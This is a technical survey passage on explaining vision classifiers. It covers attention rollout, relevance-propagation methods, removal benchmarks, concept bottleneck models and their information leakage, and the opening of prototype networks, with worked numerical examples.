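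Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this experiment detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. It also searched for new weights separately for each text, so a single trained model might never produce all of them. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that in Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments, the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

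The reply seems right about the search, because the existence of other weights that would have given the same output doesn't show that the network didn't use its own. But the reply doesn't explain the poor correlation with the other two measures, which Wiegreffe and Pinter describe as well grounded and in good agreement with each other. They also don't claim that attention is the only possible explanation. Sarpong and Commey summarise their position as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis about the model, which still needs a test.

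The replacement experiment doesn't transfer neatly to vision transformers, because they have many layers of attention and changing the weights in one layer changes the queries and keys in all later ones. Explanations based on attention still need an outside test, though. Tokens also mix in every layer, so a weight on a patch token in the last layer doesn't show where that token's information came from.

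### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by how much the output changed. The classification token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this ranking in the first layer, but only −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

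Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back through all layers. Each attention layer adds its output to its input, so the token contents $V_L$ after layer $L$ are roughly $V_{L-1} + A_L V_{L-1} = (A_L + I)V_{L-1}$, where $A_L$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again, which gives

$$R_L = \tfrac12 (A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I .$$

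Take a classification token and two patches, in that order. In layer 1 their attention rows are $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, $(0, 0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.2, 0.8)$. Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In layer 2 the classification token's row is $(0, 0.6, 0.4)$, which becomes $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Multiplying this by $R_1$ gives

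$$0.5\,(0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.3\,(0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.2\,(0, 0.1, 0.9) = (0.30,\ 0.25,\ 0.45).$$

The last layer's attention weights are 0.6 for patch 1 and 0.4 for patch 2, but rollout gives 0.25 for patch 1 and 0.45 for patch 2, because much of the information the classification token took from patch 1 in layer 2 had come from patch 2 in layer 1.

In the verb model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. But in a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, its correlation with the gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. It treats every value as a copy of its token and leaves out the small feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum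 flow from each input. Chefer and colleagues considered it too slow to include in their tests. Rollout is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods.

### Why rollout gives every class the same map

Rollout uses only the attention matrices, not the classifier head's weights for each class. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it therefore gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. Its values are also never negative, so it can't show that the zebra counted against the label "elephant".

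Chefer and colleagues fix the first problem by starting from the class and working backwards. Their method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the inputs one layer at a time:

1. They give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. In each layer, every output $i$ divides its relevance among its inputs. Input $j$, with value $x_j$ and weight $w_{ji}$, makes the positive contribution $p_{ji} = \max(0,\, x_j w_{ji})$ and receives a share in proportion to it:

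$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{p_{ji}}{\sum_k p_{ki}}\,R_i$$

3. In each attention block $b$, they multiply the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. They multiply the resulting matrices across all blocks, as in rollout, and take the row of the classification token.

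In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads and the raised plus sign stands for setting negative values to zero.

Additions and matrix products need extra care because both of their inputs depend on the image. Suppose a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion assigns the inputs relevances of 100 and −99, and such numbers can grow uncontrollably over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale them, here to 100/199 and 99/199, so that the total is still 1. This keeps the numbers small, but the map no longer shows that the second input reduced the sum. The softmax has no special rule and only has to keep the total relevance at 1, as every layer must.

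They tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, masking pixels from most to least relevant and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their maps scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout, 24.0 for the last layer's raw attention and 34.1 for Grad-CAM. A version that used only the last block scored 18.0, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the gradients and relevance rather than the product over layers.

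### AttnLRP and the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that this method still discards evidence against a class and produces coarse maps with checkerboard artefacts. AttnLRP passes relevance through every operation down to the pixels and keeps its sign. In linear layers, it divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a product of two matrices, it divides relevance equally between the two factors. For the softmax, it uses a rule derived from the function's derivative.

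Let $x_i$ be the scores that enter the softmax, $s_i$ the weights that leave it and $R'_i$ the relevance of those weights. The derivative $\partial s_j/\partial x_i$ is $s_i(1-s_i)$ when $i=j$ and $-s_i s_j$ otherwise. Multiplying it by $x_i$ and by $R'_j/s_j$, then summing over $j$, gives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

For scores of 1.1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If all the relevance, a total of 1, arrives at the first weight, the first score receives $1.1 \times (1 - 0.75)$, or about 0.27, and the second receives nothing. The other 0.73 goes to a constant term that belongs to no input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They also say that earlier methods, which forced the relevance of the inputs to sum exactly to the total,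 were often numerically unstable.

The drawback is that the pixels no longer account for the whole logit. A variant called CP-LRP avoids much of this loss. It treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, so none passes through the softmax (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). CP-LRP therefore explains what information the tokens supplied under a given attention pattern, but not why the network produced that pattern. B-cos maps have a similar limitation because they treat the cosine factors as constants.

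*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, so a programmer can run AttnLRP as an ordinary gradient computation after modifying a few non-linear layers. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier relevance methods ignore position codes, which also caused trouble for B-cos transformers, and so lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

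### Relevance rules for windowed and linear attention

Rollout is undefined for Swin, PVT and EfficientViT because, like many newer transformers, they don't have the attention matrices it needs. Swin computes attention only within small windows and has no classification token. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that takes less compute.

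Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that AttnLRP runs on such models but can fail while its maps still look sensible. On Swin, the relevance of the pixels added up to 3.08 times the logit, yet the brightest point fell on the object in 98% of images. On PVT and EfficientViT, the relevance added up to zero.

The zeros arise where AttnLRP has no rule for a normalisation layer and instead multiplies the gradient by the input. Such a layer $n$ gives the same output when its input is scaled by any positive $c$, so $n(cx) = n(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial n/\partial x_i = 0$, so the relevance sums to exactly zero.

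HiLRP avoids having to derive new rules for each model by sorting every operation into one of four types:

| Operation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Merging four neighbouring patches | Divide relevance by contribution |
| Product of two inputs | Attention weights times values | Hold the weights constant, pass all relevance to the values |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
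| Rearrangement | Cutting the grid into windows | Copy relevance to the new position |

If each step preserves the total, so does any sequence of steps. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) is also meant to work with any architecture, but it applies its rules to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records during a prediction.

In practice, HiLRP's totals at the pixels are far from exact. They came to 0.77 of the logit for Swin, 0.38 for PVT and 0.13 for the smaller of two EfficientViTs, which is too little for its map to be much of a breakdown of the logit. This is partly because a setting that reduces noise in the maps also distorts the sums.

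The headline comparison also overstates HiLRP's advantage. On the larger EfficientViT, HiLRP's brightest point fell on the object in 97% of images, against 55% for "competing methods", but the 55% is Grad-CAM's score, and AttnLRP without the new rules scored 93%. A comparison with Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of visible regions, is more convincing. On the same model, HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.42 and Grad-CAM's was 0.08, though the two methods were level on Swin.

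### Removal tests on photographs

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) compared several of these methods on one ViT-Base and introduced BiCAM, which brings the value vectors back into the attention map. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the value vector by the gradient of the class score, weights the result by the classification token's attention to that patch, and sums over the heads and the last eight layers. In the earlier example, where the attention weights were 0.9 and 0.1, BiCAM would correctly score the patches 0 and 1. It also keeps negative scores, so the zebra can count against "elephant".

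The test removes the 196 patches one by one, starting with the least important in one run and the most important in the other. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, and a higher score is better.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, several classes | COCO, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues (listed as LRP) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
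| AG-CAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout falls furthest behind on VOC and COCO, where the test pictures contain objects of several classes. This is expected, since its map can't separate the classes. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM on ImageNet is small and comes entirely from ranking the unimportant patches better. When the most important patches were removed first, AG-CAM's curve fell slightly faster than BiCAM's.

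BiCAM's settings also involve a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. On VOC, using all 12 layers instead of eight would have raised the removal score from 0.463 to 0.475, and smoothing the attention weights more would have raised it to 0.490. Su and Luo chose the settings whose maps overlapped best with the annotated objects.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, found a less clear ranking on photographs of Mexican buildings. AttnLRP did slightly better than rollout on deletion (0.315 against 0.345, lower is better) but much worse on insertion (0.55 against 0.85, higher is better). Their method rolls out each head separately and keeps only unusually high values. Its class-specific version scored 0.282 on deletion and 0.878 on insertion, and its maps correlated best with where people looked, at 0.49 against 0.41 for rollout. But the deletion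 scores varied by about 0.15 or more from image to image, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Rollout on silicon wafers

Jia and colleagues found a case where rollout scored much better than Grad-CAM. They trained four networks to sort maps of defective chips on silicon wafers into nine classes, and paired each with an explanation method suited to its architecture. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, had a deletion area of 0.211 with rollout (lower is better). The other three networks, all with Grad-CAM, scored 0.432 (Swin), 0.495 (a ResNet-18 with CBAM) and 0.525 (DenseNet-121). ViT-Tiny was nevertheless the least accurate classifier of the four.

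On their own, these numbers don't show that rollout is the better explanation. A deletion area depends on how confident a model is at the start and how quickly it loses confidence when any pixels disappear, so a fragile model can score well with a poor map. Jia and colleagues ran several controls that help separate the two effects:

- With pixels removed in random order, ViT-Tiny scored 0.480, close to the ResNet's 0.498 and DenseNet's 0.508. The transformer was therefore not much more fragile than the others.
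- With Grad-CAM in place of rollout, the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, no better than random.
- With RISE applied to all four networks, the scores lay between 0.091 and 0.130.

On the wafers, most of the gap came from the explanation methods. Grad-CAM's rankings for the two convolutional networks did about as well as random ones, so they explained almost nothing about those networks. RISE also beat rollout on the transformer, though it needs 4,000 runs of the model per image. The result is consistent with the ImageNet ranking, because Jia and colleagues didn't test rollout against its class-specific successors.

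The advantage also depended on how Jia and colleagues removed pixels. Their main test set them to zero, which on a wafer map means empty background. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's deletion area rose to 0.693 and the ResNet with Grad-CAM came first at 0.559. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognise.

On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, rollout was the worst of the four pairings even with pixels set to zero, at 0.770. RISE's scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938 across the networks, so the models may have responded very differently to missing pixels, and a comparison across them is weak evidence about the explanations. Rollout's maps nevertheless overlapped best with the defects, so it would have ranked first in a test based on human annotation.

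### Metonymy: when the beak token describes the wing

Every map of patch tokens assumes that a token mainly describes its own part of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They use "metonymy", the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related thing, to describe features of one object part that carry information about the whole object.

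One study used CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour. It divided each bird into parts, averaged the patch tokens within each part, and trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes from that average. It then subtracted the precision with the wrong parts from the precision with the right one. If tokens described only their own part, predicting wing colour from the head should work badly, and the difference should be large.

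A small difference could also arise without information passing between parts, because a bird's head and wing often do have matching colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with attention between the parts blocked in every layer, so that no information could pass between them. For the backbone DINOv3, the difference rose from 0.019 to 0.070. On CelebA, a dataset of faces whose attributes are less closely related, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. The difference also rose for every other backbone they tested both ways, including some designed to keep features local.

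An attention map can therefore highlight the beak when the prediction depends on the colour of the wing. This leakage is most serious for maps that stop at a late layer, such as raw attention or the attention that some interpretable models place on top of a pretrained backbone. BiCAM is also vulnerable because it credits the patch tokens of the last eight layers without tracing where their contents came from. Rollout and the relevance methods trace information back to the input, so they could in principle credit the wing. However, the linear classifier shows what information the features contain, not what a species classifier would use.

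Using features from RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the region of an X-ray that most strongly predicted a finding touched the area radiologists had outlined. It did in 53% of cases on average, and in 62% when the regions were isolated. For pneumothorax, isolating them raised the figure from 40% to 90%. If a model relies on the chest tube, as MedicalPatchNet did in one image, and information about the tube leaks into the lung's features, the map will highlight the lung.

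Their remedy is a two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts, and the second processes each part separately, starting again from the image. The full model's most predictive region touched the radiologists' outline in 76% of cases, against 58% for the first stage alone. The separation has to be strict, since the figure dropped to 28% with soft masks, which let through a little information from outside each part. The second stage also roughly doubles the computation.

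## Concept bottleneck models, which classify through named attributes

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "striped wing", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. The concepts describe the evidence for the label, whereas a heatmap only shows where in the image the evidence is.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two functions:

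$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the image into $k$ scores, one for each concept, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a label. (These letters follow the concept-model literature, so $g$ is the first stage here, unlike in the general formula for a backbone and head.) To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to $k$ units and train each unit to match one human-annotated concept. In their bird classifier, $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species' logit is a weighted sum of concept scores plus a constant. Other systems use if-then rules instead of a linear layer.

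They compare three training schemes:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the annotated concepts and fits $f$ to the labels with the annotated concepts as input. At test time $f$ receives predicted concepts, which it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way but then fits $f$ on the predictions of $g$, so $f$ can adapt to its errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. The label loss now shapes $g$ as well, and a small $\lambda$ lets the concept scores drift away from their annotated meanings.

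Koh and colleagues tested the models on CUB-200 with 112 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The X-ray models predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives their root mean square error.

| Training | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 |
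| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

The concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts like the water behind the pelican. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

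The bird annotations for single photographs are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species, a change that matters for later results. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked as showing black wings, all of them are labelled as having black wings, even those where the wings are out of sight.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Since $f$ receives only the concept scores, a person can change one of them and recompute the label. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose a model has to tell a yellow-billed cuckoo from a black-billed one using three concepts, with the following invented scores and weights:

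| Concept | Score | Weight for yellow-billed | Weight for black-billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black beak | 0.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Reddish wing | 0.6 | 2 | −1 |
| White belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The logit for the yellow-billed cuckoo is $-0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and for the black-billed cuckoo it is $0.3 - 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.6$. Softmax gives the yellow-billed cuckoo a probability of 79%. A birdwatcher sees that the beak is black and sets the first score to 1. The logits become $-2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.1$ and $3 - 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.3$, so the probability of the black-billed cuckoo rises to 96%.

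In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives unbounded concept logits instead of values between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training values if it is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

They simulated the expert by replacing the predicted concept values with the annotated ones. On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of related concepts. The independent models gained the most because their label predictor had been trained on true concepts. For an X-ray model trained jointly with a small $\lambda$, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, evidently because its scores did not represent the concepts they were named after.

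### Concepts from language models

Annotating every training image with a hundred attributes is expensive. Label-free concept bottleneck models avoid this by using phrases that a language model such as GPT-3 generates to describe each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP then measures how well each image matches each phrase, and these similarities replace the human annotations.

Concept bottleneck models are practical for ImageNet. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.6% accuracy for its own system, CBM-Suite, compared with 72.0% for the original label-free model and 84.0% for LaBo, another early system. These systems use different backbones, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the concepts. A fairer comparison, using the same backbone for both models, comes from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a strong recent backbone,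 CBM-Suite reached 96.1% and a linear classifier on the same features reached 96.6%. With a ResNet-50, the figures were 90.1% and 91.3%.

Other work does without the fixed list of phrases. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from features that a separate network has found in a frozen backbone. It adds them one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the bottleneck's remaining errors, and comes close to the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier with a small set. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with a free-form caption and classifies the image from that text.

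### How concept scores leak

All of this assumes that a concept score carries only the information its name suggests. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates how this can fail with a classifier whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts should not distinguish them. But $g$ may learn to give cats, for example, 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs the reverse. A person reading the scores would conclude only that both animals have fur and a tail, while $f$ can use the small difference between the scores to classify them correctly. This is called leakage, and it affects models with soft concepts, whose label predictor receives continuous scores.

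Joint training directly rewards such codes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with a single concept each. If the bottleneck worked, such a model could do little better than a predictor given the true value of that concept. These predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts.

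Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training, and sequential training also seemed to remove the incentive, since $g$ is trained without the labels. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage with sequential training too. They trained a network on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and useless for any task. Yet a second network used the two concept scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies systematically among the other digits, and that variation happens to help separate odd digits from even ones.

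Label-free models have a further problem when both stages are linear. If $z$ is the backbone's feature vector, the logits are $W_f W_c z$, where $W_c$ computes the concepts and $W_f$ the labels. Their product is a single matrix, so with enough concepts $W_f$ can undo whatever $W_c$ did. With two features $a$ and $b$, for example, any linear class score can be rewritten in terms of two arbitrary "concepts", $a+b$ and $a-b$. The score $5a + b$ equals $3(a+b) + 2(a-b)$, whatever the concepts are named.

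Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Linear models reached more than 85% accuracy when their concepts were terms from Roman law, and also when they were random strings such as "hboxpfschan". The researchers then put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, which prevents the two matrices from merging. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. This drop is an improvement, but accuracy with meaningless concepts was still near 60%, where guessing would give 1%.

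*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) runs a similar check by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. The paper concludes that the original label-free model "leaks strongly" through its continuous scores.

### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass $f$ only yes-or-no values, known as hard concepts. This removes the decimals that encoded cat or dog. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts brought it down to about 0.5, as they should.

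On real images, hard concepts can be very costly. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard and three soft models on three datasets. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Soft concepts | Hard concepts | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 70–74 | 72–73 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part | 80–83 | 52–70 | 89 |
| PartImageNet | 71–75 | 9–10 | 77 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models therefore did nearly as well as the concepts allow. The soft models were about six times as accurate as that classifier, so most of their accuracy must have come from information in the scores other than the concepts.

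Havasi and colleagues had proposed a better concept predictor for hard models, which uses earlier concept predictions to make later ones and so avoids implausible combinations like "fur" and "scales". Better predictions can't supply information that the list of concepts lacks, however, and this model scored 9% on PartImageNet in Alshami and colleagues' comparison.

The good result on CUB-200 is less reassuring than it looks, because after the majority vote every species has its own combination of concepts. A network can recognise the species by any cue and then output that species' list of concepts, which would give perfect concept accuracy without leaking information through the decimal values of the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

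Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much the concepts alone can explain by training classifiers on the original annotations of each photograph. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy. This isn't a strict upper limit, because each image was annotated by one person, who made mistakes. The majority-vote labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model with concept accuracy of 95% or more on the majority-vote labels must therefore report features that the annotator didn't see in the photograph.

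### Sparse final layers

Another approach limits how many concepts $f$ can use. A penalty on the weights during training pushes most of them to zero, so each class depends on a few concepts and a person can read the whole list. The penalty also makes it harder for $f$ to rely on unintended information encoded across hundreds of concept scores.

The evidence that sparsity prevents leakage is weak. Tapli and colleagues include a sparsity penalty in their training loss, but their linear models still did as well with random strings as with relevant phrases. The original label-free model also has a sparse final layer, and it leaked in the shuffling test. No experiment covered here varied sparsity alone, so a much stronger penalty might reduce leakage. A short list of weights is still easier to read, but leaky concepts can make it as misleading as a long one.

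### Side channels and the case for some leakage

If the concepts are incomplete, the missing information can travel by a separate route. Havasi and colleagues add a few unnamed yes-or-no units next to the named concepts. They also measure how far the named ones suffice, with the score

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A score of 1 means that the image $x$ tells nothing about the label $y$ beyond what the concepts $c$ already tell. A user who needs a full explanation can average over the unnamed units and get a prediction from the named concepts alone.

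Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel makes interventions unreliable, because it may carry the same concept that the person is trying to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that training with an extra loss term can solve this. The term penalises the model for predicting the wrong label when all named concepts are set to their true values. This trains $f$ to rely on the named units for what they describe and to use the rest only for what is missing.

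Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB-200 with only 22 concepts. A non-leaky model reached 47.6% accuracy, and a model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. The larger model predicted the concepts about as well and responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units for each species matched those in the non-leaky model, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the extra loss term. Two training runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5.

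The experiment shows that leakage need not ruin interventions, but the explanation is still incomplete because the 26-point gain depends on information that no named concept describes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and replies that a non-leaky model with missing concepts can't explain more and is less accurate. That is a fair defence of the model as a tool, provided users know that the listed concepts are only part of the reason for a classification.

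Some architectures have a side channel that is harder to notice. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector and shows the user a single score derived from it, but $f$ uses the vectors. With concept labels for individual photographs, Saralajew and colleagues measured 67.5% accuracy for such a model, but only 52.2% for a linear classifier on the displayed scores. The user sees only a summary of what $f$ receives, so even the second stage is not fully open.

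Standard measures can miss a bypass of this kind. A common leakage score compares how much each predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one architecture and 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck. The first score is low because that architecture predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

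### Restricting where a concept may look

A concept score may come from the wrong part of the picture even if it carries no hidden code. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's Grad-CAM map fell inside the annotated part. The share was 26 to 40% on CUB-200 and 6 to 7% on Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller. Guided Grad-CAM gave 53 to 68% on CUB-200, but that method failed the randomisation test, so the higher figure is less reliable.

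A test that doesn't depend on heatmaps supports the same conclusion. It uses synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute has been replaced with one the species doesn't have. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is below chance, so they seem to have memorised which concepts go with which species.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, train label-free models to predict each concept from the part of the image that shows it. GPT-4o supplies concepts that combine a part with an attribute, such as "black beak", and the model learns one feature vector for each. CLIP compares small crops of the image with these phrases to estimate which concepts each location might show. An extra loss then trains the concept predictor to rely on the locations that best match each concept's vector. On four datasets, including 398 animal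 classes from ImageNet, this improved localisation at similar accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the body part that each concept refers to. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the concept scores of label-free models kept 87 to 90% of their value. Blacking out part of an image is an imperfect test, but it usually lowers scores too much, so it doesn't easily explain why these scores hardly fell.

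Saralajew and colleagues impose a strict limit instead of a training incentive. They compute every concept score from a single small patch with a BagNet backbone, then measure how well a linear classifier can predict the species from the scores:

| Backbone | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0 | 32.0 |
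| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy comes close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support. Most of the ResNet-50's additional accuracy therefore seems to come from context outside the patch, although changing the backbone may alter more than the field of view. Joint training raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy to 55% but cut its concept accuracy to 71%, so the label loss can push species information even into local scores.

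The patches were also often the wrong ones. When the model trained on majority-vote labels, its strongest patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It often used the head to predict the colour of the wing or tail, because the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. Training on the annotations of individual photographs changed these figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but the tail and legs remained below 10%. Restricting the field of view shows exactly which patch produced a score, but it doesn't ensure that the patch contains the named feature.

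### From pixels to concepts and from concepts to label

In a model without a side channel, the explanation faithfully describes how the concept scores produce the label. If $f$ is linear, each concept contributes its weight times its score, and anyone can check the sum. An ordinary deep network computes the scores from pixels, and they have names only because the network was trained to match annotations. Checking whether these names are accurate requires the same outside tests as a heatmap.

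Saralajew and colleagues ran such a test by blurring the part that each concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so losing that evidence affected the label but barely changed the concept scores.

This also limits what a correction means. When the birdwatcher sets "black beak" to 1, the weights determine exactly how this affects the two cuckoos. But $f$ learned those weights from the scores that $g$ produced, at least in sequential and joint training. If the beak score tracked the pattern of the head, the weight of 3 measures how much that pattern counts, and the correction applies this weight to the birdwatcher's judgement about the beak.

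## ProtoPNet, which compares image parts with learned examples

A prototype network also bases its label on a list of scores, but each score measures how closely some part of the image resembles a patch of a training photograph. Nobody has to name or annotate the parts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, the design that most later systems modify. Its explanation for a sparrow takes the form "this head looks like that head", with a picture of each.

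### From distances to a class score

ProtoPNet takes the convolutional layers of a pretrained network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1 by 1 filters. Together, these layers turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 feature map, or 49 feature vectors. The network also stores prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length. On CUB-200, each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

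For each prototype $p_j$, the network computes the squared distance $d^2 = \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$ to each of the 49 feature vectors $z$ and converts it into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The similarity is highest, at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, when the two vectors are identical, and it approaches zero as they move apart. The prototype's score is the largest of the 49 similarities, so it measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the image. Each logit is a weighted sum of these scores.

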